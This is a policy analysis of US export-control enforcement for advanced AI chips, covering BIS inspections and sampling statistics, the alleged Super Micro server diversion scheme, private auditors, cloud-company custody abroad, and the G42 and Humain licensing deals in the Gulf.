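BIS calls its visits and inquiries abroad end-use checks. Before it decides on a license application, BIS can use a pre-license check to establish that the buyer exists, does the business it claims to do and has somewhere to put the chips. In a post-shipment verification, an officer asks to see the goods after delivery and can establish what is in the building that day.

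BIS has little capacity for inspections or audits after shipment. It makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across everything it controls, from chips to machine tools, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. Grunewald thinks very few of these are routine checks on AI chips. BIS has had about a dozen export control officers abroad in recent years. Just one officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, which include four of the five countries for which BIS added a license requirement in November 2026.

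BIS's budget was $191 million in fiscal 2025 and about $235 million in fiscal 2026. The Trump administration requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would fully close the gap. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recommends spending more on officers in transshipment hubs, supply-chain analysis software, and joint investigations with customs authorities in places such as Malaysia and the UAE. The November rule will bring BIS more license applications. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS has not shown how much of the problem new licensing would solve, compared with better enforcement of existing controls.

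BIS can make so few visits that it mostly follows leads. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the leads come from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies that report themselves, and earlier checks. This approach has exposed some large smuggling rings, but to estimate how many chips are missing overall, BIS would have to check buyers it has no reason to suspect.

American officers also need the host government's permission to inspect a site abroad, such as a warehouse in Johor, and that government can stall. Under a policy that BIS announced in October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which bars it from license exceptions. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, its main export blacklist. The policy gives companies a reason to press their own governments, but four months is enough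 time to empty a data center. A license can require the buyer to agree to inspections in advance, but the United States still needs an agreement with the host government to secure its consent.

### Inspecting a data center

Avellar and Grunewald describe what a good inspection would involve. The buyer first sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will be present. On arrival, the inspectors check the staff's credentials, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory, take photographs stamped with the time and place, and file a report. BIS could carry out the inspection itself or leave it to an auditor.

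A serial number on a sticker is weak evidence of a chip's identity because anyone can print a sticker. Inspectors can run a stronger but slower test by switching the chip on and having it sign a challenge, as it would for a landmark server checking its location.

Inspection is the most expensive of the common methods because it requires travel, skilled staff and the data center's time. It also can't show what happens to the chips after the inspectors leave. Inspectors who visit only declared sites will not find undeclared ones. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on visits to declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Inspectors can discover that servers are missing from a data center, but investigators have to find them.

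### The Super Micro case

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

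The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for their own use. According to the department, Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, and they went on from there to Company-1. The department also alleges that a logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, and that nobody involved had a license for this.

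According to the Department of Justice, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports usually give this as the value of the diverted goods, but the Department's only figure for diversion covers a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers went to China.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor, managed what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data center space for everything it was buying.

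When Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly showed its auditors dummy servers, which were non-working physical replicas. Prosecutors say they staged thousands in all. That December, the Commerce Department conducted its own post-shipment verification. According to the indictment, Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies for the visit, using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Sun is accused of lying to the Commerce officer during the inspection, and Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The Department of Justice describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say that the officer was fooled.

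Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The plea settles Sun's guilt on those counts, but it doesn't prove every detail of the indictment or decide the case against the other two defendants. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

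Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the defendants deceived it. An investigation led by its board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. But the company has since received inquiries from BIS, the Securities and Exchange Commission and foreign authorities, and a grand jury subpoena that also covers its compliance program (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*).

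If the allegations are true, license conditions should not rely on the seller alone to do the checking. Super Micro's compliance staff were right to be suspicious, but more powerful people in the company had reasons to keep selling. The case is also a reason to use simple physical tests, because an auditor who picked a server at random and plugged it in would have exposed the dummies. Delay-based checks would have helped too, because dummies cannot respond to signals from a landmark server.

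### How many chips to check

An inspector doesn't need to test every chip. If a fraction *f* of the fleet is missing and the inspector looks for *n* chips chosen at random from the list, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance that any one chip is present is (1 − *f*), so the chance that all *n* chips checked are present is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 5% of the chips are missing and the inspector checks 60, that chance is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 0.05, so the inspector finds at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

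| Share of fleet missing | Chance that 60 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so sixty checks work about as well on 100,000 chips as on 10,000. They are good at detecting the sale of a large part of a shipment but often miss losses of a few chips at a time. In a fleet of 20,000, 1% is 200 chips, or 25 servers, and a single inspection would miss a loss of that size more often than not. Repeated visits help, since five visits with 60 fresh random checks each give about the same chance of detecting a loss as one visit with 300, provided that the missing chips stay missing.

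The formula holds only if the inspector draws the sample from a complete list of the delivered chips and the buyer cannot influence or predict the choice. It does not hold, for example, if the buyer chooses which racks the inspector sees. Checking all eight chips in each of eight servers is also a much weaker test than checking one chip in each of 64 servers, because smugglers usually move whole servers.

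The other main assumption is that the inspector can recognize a fake. Suppose the buyer has replaced 5% of the chips with dummies. If inspectors recognize half the dummies they check, the chance of catching the buyer with 60 checks falls from 95% to 78%. If they recognize none, the chance is zero however many chips they check. The Super Micro allegations are close to this last case. When most of the servers in a warehouse are dummies, testing one or two properly is more useful than reading the stickers on a thousand.

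A missing chip isn't proof of smuggling, because the buyer may have replaced it. One American supercomputing center replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year. At that rate, an inspector checking a sample of 60 chips against a year-old list would find at least one missing about 24% of the time. The buyer therefore has to record replacements as they happen.

### Video inspections and return requests

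BIS or an auditor could save the cost of travel by inspecting over video, using either fixed cameras or a live walkthrough. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material with fixed cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch test stands for missile engines. For chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that prove their identity with a built-in key, each placed in view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. In a live walkthrough, an employee carries a camera and the auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

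Both are cheaper than a visit and easier to fake. Avellar and Grunewald worry most about video that AI generates in real time, but a smuggler might not need it, because the video could show real servers in Shenzhen. The auditor would have to rely on the camera's location data, which the smuggler could try to forge, or combine the tour with a delay check. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective, while CSET's researchers consider it too insecure to count as verification. Video seems good enough to clear up a small discrepancy at a data center with a good record, but not to decide whether the operator of a suspicious one is honest.

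A return request gives the buyer a day or two to send a randomly chosen chip to a US embassy or similar office, where staff check it and send it back. This avoids having to judge a distant building. If the chip reaches the office on time, it was probably in or near the country.

The buyer pays to remove and ship the chip. BIS could lend a replacement, and data centers swap failed chips anyway. The embassy needs secure storage and staff who can tell a genuine chip from a copy, so Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

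The deadline may be too long, though. A flight from Hong Kong to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler with a cooperative customer in Shenzhen could have one chip carried back within a day and mail it from a local address. BIS could make this much harder by asking for 20 chips at once from different servers, with a 24-hour limit. A smuggler could also swap serial numbers, so the embassy would need a test machine to confirm the key inside each chip.

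### Private auditors

Grunewald proposes having private firms do most of the inspecting. BIS would accredit the auditors and approve their plans. A license or license exception would require the importer to hire an accredited auditor, who would report any sign of a violation to BIS. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, or new specialists could compete for the work. No such accreditation system exists yet.

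Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. That is 840 inspections a year, more than half the number BIS now does worldwide across all products. They would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

These figures imply about $3,000 per inspection, which would pay for a local auditor but hardly for a team flown in from Washington. The estimate also depends on large sites, because 420 visits in six months can cover 95% of a million chips only if each visit covers about 2,300 on average. Auditors would visit the larger sites more often, so an obscure company with 64 chips in a rented room might wait years for a visit, and such buyers can be the riskiest. Licenses for new or little-known buyers should therefore set a minimum number of visits.

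Even if auditing cost several times the estimate, it would add almost nothing to the price of the chips. It still looks like a supplement to delay checks, because a network of landmarks could check every connected chip daily for about the same cost.

Grunewald's very rough estimate is that BIS would need about three people for two to five months to set up the program and six to 14 people to run it. This is a small staff compared with what BIS would need to do the inspections itself.

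The main weakness is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who finds nothing wrong may be hired again, and the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro indictment is an extreme example. Under the proposal, BIS could penalize auditors who don't carry out their plans. It could go further by assigning each buyer an auditor, with a new one every year or two, and repeating a few inspections itself. If BIS finds an empty rack where an auditor reported a full one, it can withdraw the firm's accreditation, which would hurt the firm far more than losing one client.

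### What a violation can cost

BIS can fine a company without going to court, up to about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The second limit matters more for AI chips because an illegal shipment worth $100 million could bring a fine of $200 million. In 2023, Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million for selling disk drives to the Chinese company Huawei.

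Each willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Prison frightens individuals in a way that fines on companies don't, but prosecution is slow and requires having the defendant in custody. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, so Sun's sentencing will come almost four years later.

BIS can restrict permissions much faster. It may suspend or revoke a license without notice, which blocks any chips the exporter has not yet delivered. It can also issue a temporary denial order or put a company on the Entity List. American suppliers need a license to sell to a listed company, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. A small reseller can respond by closing and reopening under another name, but this is harder for a company with a large data center, a reputation and bank loans.

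The buyer may lose technical support as well. US rules forbid anyone from servicing a controlled product that they know is the subject of an export violation, so once Nvidia learns that chips were diverted, it cannot repair them or replace failed parts. This penalty is mild because the chips keep running, their owner can copy public software updates from elsewhere, and businesses in China already repair smuggled processors.

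### A state-owned buyer

Several of the largest prospective buyers are wholly or partly owned by governments. Humain, for example, belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. If such a company broke its license, the United States could make it pay a fine only if it had assets in the country or wanted to keep doing business there. State ownership doesn't rule out prosecution. In 2023, the Supreme Court held that the main US law on sovereign immunity did not shield Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, from criminal charges. But executives who stay in their own country are safe from US arrest unless their government hands them over.

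State-owned buyers are also harder to inspect, because the government that has to let the inspectors in owns the company they suspect. The license for a state-owned buyer should therefore require both the government and the company to consent to inspections in writing before the first chip ships.

Cutting off supply is the penalty most likely to reach such a company, and the ZTE case is a good precedent. In 2018, BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a partly state-owned Chinese telecommunications firm that had broken an earlier export settlement. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. To get the ban lifted, it paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the US government.

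The same case shows how politics can weaken the penalty. President Trump intervened on ZTE's behalf after speaking with China's president, and the ban lasted about three months. ZTE also depended on American parts that it could not replace quickly, and a ban would do much less harm to a buyer that can switch to another supplier.

BIS can protect its leverage by spreading out deliveries. Suppose a license covers 20,000 chips in four lots of 5,000, and each lot ships only after the previous one has passed an inspection. A buyer who diverted the first lot would risk losing the other 15,000. If all 20,000 arrived at once, BIS could only threaten to withhold future generations of chips.

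### Countries that tolerate evasion

In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also says that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. Those countries could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies and individuals who take part in the evasion could face temporary export bans or be placed on the Entity List.

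A ministry that would ignore a fine on one of its state-owned companies might not ignore restrictions on the whole country's exports to the United States. But those restrictions would also hurt many firms that had no part in chip smuggling, and American importers would share the cost. Lowering a country's status under export controls is easier for BIS, since it runs that system itself. Threatening new license requirements would not deter Malaysia or Singapore, which already have them, so for those countries BIS would have to deny licenses or use a stronger measure.

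Commerce says only that it "will consider" these steps, which leaves it free to excuse a useful ally. The threat would be more convincing if BIS published what it expects of a government, such as allowing an end-use check within two weeks, sharing customs records on AI servers and prosecuting smugglers under local law. Some governments already prosecute smugglers. *Super Micro (NASDAQ: SMCI) Stock Price Slides* (Prior, 2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 over an alleged scheme to export AI servers. Taiwan's police can arrest a broker in Taipei without waiting for an extradition.

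## American cloud companies as custodians abroad

BIS can avoid some of the difficulty of enforcing conditions on foreign buyers by having a large American cloud company, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, hold the chips instead. The company owns or operates the data center and rents out computing power, so local customers can use the chips without possessing them.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, suggest that American companies act as custodians of large chip shipments to the Gulf, through subsidiaries or joint ventures. They argue that officials can worry less about diversion if an American company is "ultimately on the hook".

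### What a custodian does

A custodian controls the building with guards, cameras and locked server halls. It checks the backgrounds of its staff and contractors, and limits how many of them can open a rack or log in as an administrator. It also screens its customers and can cut one off within minutes.

A custodian needs an inventory that tracks every chip from delivery to disposal. Hyperscalers already keep most of these records for accounting and repairs, and their management software quickly detects when a server stops responding. Disposal needs particular care, because a chip too slow for a hyperscaler may still be worth smuggling. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put a chip's useful life at three to five years, so a large operator is always retiring some. The custodian would report all of this to BIS, along with any suspicious customers.

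The company's control over the chips depends on what it owns. If it rents space in a local developer's building, the landlord may employ the guards. If it only manages servers that belong to a local company, the owner could end the contract and keep the chips.

A hyperscaler loses money if someone steals one of its servers, because an eight-chip H100 server that is always busy earns about $175,000 a year at $2.50 per chip-hour. A reseller makes its money when it sells a server and has little reason to care what happens to it afterward. The hyperscaler also needs BIS's approval for shipments to many other countries, and US courts can reach its assets and executives without extradition.

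The charges against a co-founder of Super Micro suggest that a company is not a reliable custodian just because it is American. But Super Micro sells servers, so the people accused stood to gain sales from diversion. A cloud company rents out the use of chips it owns, which brings its interests closer to those of BIS in preventing theft. Its interests are no closer in choosing customers, because revenue from a prohibited customer is worth as much as revenue from any other.

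### Global approval under the Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule would have made custody central to US policy. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how companies and countries would get access to large clusters of chips in exchange for accepting certain security measures. Cloud companies with "universal" status could build data centers in most of the world after a single approval.

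The rule allowed these companies to install no more than 7% of their computing power in any one country outside the group of close partners, and no more than 25% in all such countries together. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of one million H100s could have placed up to 70,000 in the UAE, and would have needed at least four such countries to use its full 25%.

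The caps limited how much a company could lose if one host government seized its data centers, but they were still generous. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that for the largest companies, the 7% cap would probably have exceeded 320,000 H100 equivalents by 2027, the most an approved foreign company could have bought under the rule. BIS never put the caps into practice.

### Microsoft in the UAE

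Microsoft's business in the UAE is the best public example of custody under actual licenses. Microsoft (2025) reported that licenses from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, in newer GB300s.

These are not counts of actual chips. The A100 is an older chip with a TPP of 4,992, a little under a third of the H100's. If Microsoft's equivalents are based on arithmetic speed, the licenses come to:

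| Licenses | A100 equivalents | H100 equivalents | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | 21,500 | 6,800 | 107 million |
| September 2025 | 60,400 | 19,000 | 302 million |
| Total | 81,900 | 25,800 | 409 million |

Each processor in a GB300 does 16-bit arithmetic about eight times as fast as an A100, so the 2025 licenses may cover only about 7,500 processors. The licenses add nearly three times the computing power Microsoft already had in the UAE, so the total almost quadruples, rather than nearly tripling as Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reports.

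Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered exporting tens of thousands of chips to the Gulf over two to three years a manageable risk, if the main aim is to keep frontier AI development in the United States. Microsoft's total is within that range, and the largest American data centers have grown since they wrote.

Microsoft has published less about the safeguards than about the chips. It mentions "strong cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions" in the earlier licenses and "updated and stringent technology safeguards" in the later ones. It also describes a binding agreement it made with G42, the UAE's leading AI company, in April 2024, when it invested $1.5 billion in the firm. Both companies promised to meet or exceed US standards in areas including cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer screening. The US and UAE governments advised on the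 text.

The agreement became more important in July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE to Country Group A:5. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the move removed the limits on Chinese remote access to data centers in the UAE, because the licenses contained those limits. A contract between two companies can survive such a change, but BIS is not a party to it, and the companies could presumably agree to weaken it.

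A planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi would use American custody on a much larger scale. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20% going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating data centers there. The American share would be 400,000 chips a year, or the equivalent of a million H100s at the ratio of 2.5 H100s per chip that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy give for the GB200. However, G42 leads the campus project, so American operators there could depend on an Emirati company for their buildings and power.

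### The exclusion for US-headquartered companies

The November 2026 rule gives American companies an advantage in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) explains that the new license requirement does not apply if the ultimate consignee or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, provided the reporting requirements are met. Google could bring 10,000 chips to Johor without a license, while a Malaysian company there would need one for the same chips.

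According to Morrison Foerster, the duty to report falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. So if a server builder in Taiwan ships servers to Google in Johor, the builder has to report. If Google later moves them to Bangkok, Google becomes the reexporter and has to report the move. The most useful report for checking a custodian would be a regular inventory from the cloud company, not just a record of delivery.

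The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists only two conditions for the exclusion in its summary of the rule, headquarters and reporting. The Diffusion Rule also required security standards and capped each country's share. BIS is in effect using nationality as a substitute for good custody, so a small American startup with a rented server room now seems to qualify as easily as Microsoft, although it has much less to lose and far fewer guards.

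A company's nationality can also change. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. The exclusion depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on who owns its shares. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, it could apparently supply its own data centers in Malaysia without a license, even if its managers and main customers stayed in Abu Dhabi.

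### Custody compared with chip features

Custody works well against chip theft, and it is available now. Shipments can go directly from the server builder to the data center, bypassing the small resellers who are often the weak point. But BIS has to trust the company's inventory. A signed reply from each chip would give BIS evidence that does not depend on the company's honesty, and a hyperscaler could add this check cheaply.

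A chip cannot identify who is behind an account, so someone has to check whether a remote customer is forbidden, and a custodian is well placed to do it. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that American companies have a limited view of how customers use their chips. Until recently, these companies were also free to rent chips to many Chinese companies.

Section 744.24 now requires a license for large rentals to Chinese companies from data centers abroad, and the exclusion for American companies does not apply to this requirement. The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is about 3% of what Microsoft's UAE licenses cover, so a hyperscaler could exceed it with one medium-sized customer.

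Custody is weakest against a host government, which can seize the data center by sending police and ordering local staff to cooperate. The company could protect its customers' data by locking accounts and erasing encryption keys before it lost control, but the government's engineers could then wipe the servers and install publicly available software. A location check would not help, since the chips would still be in the right country. Operating licenses that expire would stop the chips within weeks, but they are only a proposal.

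Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt that a state could easily nationalize several companies' data centers and combine them to train one large model. A state that seized the data centers would also lose access to replacements for their chips, which last only a few years. A government is more likely to use its laws to make the custodian accept a customer or hand over data than to seize the data centers. Neither custody nor chip features determine which country's orders the company must follow.

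A thief can steal a model's weights by copying them, even if every chip stays in place and passes every location check. Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and a server has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it. Confidential computing helps protect the weights from dishonest staff, but otherwise the defense depends on the operator. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would require large data centers to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI securely and to meet the security standards that apply to federal contractors.

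Hyperscalers can afford better security than most local companies, but they have also been breached. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary, whose department runs BIS. A federal review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

Custody is therefore the better safeguard for customers and model weights, while expiring operating licenses would be better against seizure. The two work best together against chip theft. BIS could make this combination a condition of the exclusion by asking American companies to run location checks on their own chips.

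### Host governments and local competitors

Host governments often want chips under their own control. Microsoft calls G42 the UAE's "sovereign AI company". According to Semafor, Microsoft presented its license as a "first step" toward Emirati access. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can compel an American company to hand over data it stores abroad. A ministry with sensitive records may prefer a local provider for that reason alone.

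The reporting arrangements can add to the resentment. In December 2026, Malaysia asked the United States for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips because its authorities lacked proper records, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). BIS could share reports from American data centers with the host government, which would cost little and help local police look for missing servers.

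Local cloud companies complain that their American competitors can get the same chips sooner and with less uncertainty. EconoTimes reports that Singapore's government is looking for ways to give local companies and other legitimate businesses there trusted access to chips. Basing access on chip features could be fairer than basing it on nationality, because a Malaysian company can buy chips with location checks but cannot easily change its nationality. Cotton (2025) asked the Commerce Department to consider testing software and firmware safeguards on chips shipped to Malaysia, with faster customs clearance for chips that had them. A local company that accepted such checks, along with the inspections and customer screening that BIS expects of a custodian, would have a good case for similar treatment.

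### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

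Amazon divides its UAE operation into three zones so that customers can move their work if one fails. Iranian drones knocked out two of them. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026) and expected a "prolonged" recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Kahn reports that the outages affected banking and payments (*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

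Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July, while its servers in both countries were still offline, according to Just Security. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had also threatened Stargate UAE, a data center project on the Abu Dhabi campus. Tom's Hardware reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon. American ownership may therefore reduce the risk that chips are smuggled out of a data center but increase the risk of a military attack on it.

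An attack also makes it harder to account for the chips. Destroyed and stolen chips both stop responding to landmarks, and someone could remove working servers from a damaged building while most of the staff are gone. A license for a data center in a conflict zone should require the company to secure the site, recover serial numbers from the wreckage where it can, and report any chips it cannot find to BIS.

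The war has also weakened the business case. Just Security cites a model in which the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data center before the war, slightly less than the United States. With a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs (excluding computing equipment) and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment a year, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States. If American companies therefore build less in the Gulf, governments there will have to rely more on their own companies, and BIS will again have to write conditions for foreign owners.

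## The Gulf deals and their conditions

The closest case to a real test of conditional sales began in November 2025, when BIS set conditions of this kind for two foreign buyers, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy tens of thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips if it met security and reporting requirements. Less than eight months later, BIS let G42 buy chips without a license, while Humain still needs one.

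### G42 and Huawei

The US government began restricting chip sales to the Gulf in 2023. That August, Nvidia told investors that it needed licenses to sell some A100s and H100s to certain Middle Eastern countries. In October, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its license requirement to Country Group D:4, which then included the UAE and Saudi Arabia. US officials worried more about Chinese companies obtaining the chips there than about what the two countries would do with them.

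G42 was a particular worry because it had worked with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company on BIS's Entity List. To get American chips, G42 promised to give up Chinese hardware. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company could not work with both sides. When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, the New York Times reported that the security arrangement behind the deal included removing Chinese equipment from G42's operations.

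An inspector could check this promise fairly easily, since Huawei's servers and switches are easy to identify, but nobody has published the results of an inspection. In July 2026, Just Security still cited G42's reported ties to Huawei as a possible reason for the State Department's caution about exports. Removing the equipment also wouldn't stop G42 from renting American chips to a Chinese customer.

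### The announcements of May 2025

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. Saudi Arabia had just founded the AI company Humain, and Nvidia said it would sell Humain several hundred thousand chips over five years. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus, which would start with a 1-gigawatt data center. Under a preliminary agreement on chip imports, the Emirati company G42 would have received 100,000 chips a year.

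The governments also announced some conditions. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States, and to finance American data centers at least as large as its own. The campus would serve American cloud companies and other approved providers, which would have to check their customers strictly. These were political promises, and the announcements did not explain who would verify the customer checks or what would happen if the UAE fell behind on its investments.

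BIS had abandoned the Diffusion Rule just before the trip, but the chips still needed licenses under an older requirement that covered both countries.

### 35,000 chips each

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 Blackwell-class chips to each company, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. At the B200's TPP of about 36,000, each allocation comes to roughly 1.26 billion TPP, three times what Microsoft's UAE licenses cover. But each allocation was about a third of what G42 had wanted for a single year, and 6% of the 600,000 chips Humain had advertised for the next three years.

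The department made the approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. Very little is known about the terms:

| Term | What is public | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Security and reporting | That both companies had to meet requirements, but not what they were | Commerce Department announcement |
| Chinese remote access | That licenses for the UAE limited it, but not how | Just Security |
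| Investment in the United States | The UAE's general pledge; its link to the licenses rests on unnamed sources | Government announcements and press reports |
| Removal of Chinese equipment | G42's promise, but not whether the license repeated it | G42's chief executive and press reports |
| Location check or other chip feature | Nothing | No public source |

BIS probably did not require a chip-level safeguard in the confidential terms, because Nvidia did not announce its location software until December 2025, a month after the approvals. The terms probably covered conventional measures, such as guards, customer screening and inventories. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives some support for this. It describes compliance frameworks covering physical security, cybersecurity and diversion that some Emirati companies built to satisfy earlier US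 authorizations.

According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to keep its promises to invest. This condition differed from the security conditions because Emirati investment in the United States doesn't help BIS find chips that go missing in the UAE. Combining the two kinds of condition also makes it hard to tell how much of the delay came from security checks and how much from bargaining over money.

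Deliveries were slow. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services are reportedly using them. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size. Just Security attributes much of the delay to disputes within the US government. The war with Iran also disrupted Gulf ports.

The approvals are good evidence that large foreign buyers will accept conditions to get chips. They are much weaker evidence that the conditions work, because BIS had little time to test them, perhaps on few chips, and has published nothing about how either company complied.

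### The rule of July 2026

BIS changed the UAE's status on July 10, 2026, and published the rule four days later as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Moving the UAE out of Country Group D:4 and into A:5 would by itself have ended the enforcement of the license requirement for advanced chips. BIS chose to keep the requirement for the UAE but exempted the buyers on a new list, called Supplement No. 8:

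- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. An unlisted startup in Dubai still needs a license, even to take over used servers from G42. Other companies can apply to join the list, and BIS promises to consider their compliance record. The secretary of commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Departments of Defense and Energy, which review ordinary license applications.

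The list contains no security or reporting conditions. It gives no addresses for G42 or Core42, so it doesn't tie their chips to particular data centers. The same rule opens an existing license exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, to some listed buyers of military and other sensitive goods. Morgan Lewis notes that users of that exception must meet certification, notification and recordkeeping requirements. Those requirements don't apply to the chips, because listed buyers receive them under an exemption from the license requirement rather than a license exception.

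G42 and Core42 have their approval only until April 6, 2027. BIS says in the rule's preamble that they will have to apply to keep it unless they have "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule never defines this phrase. But the regulation itself ends the approval on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and does not mention the companies' nationality.

BIS also intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi. MGX is not on the list, so its purchases still need licenses, to which BIS can attach conditions.

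### The Commerce Department's reasons

Most of the reasons BIS gave relate to the alliance with the UAE. The UAE has worked with the United States for decades against Iran and Iranian-backed armed groups, and BIS credits it with a key role in the 2026 war. The UAE is also the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States.

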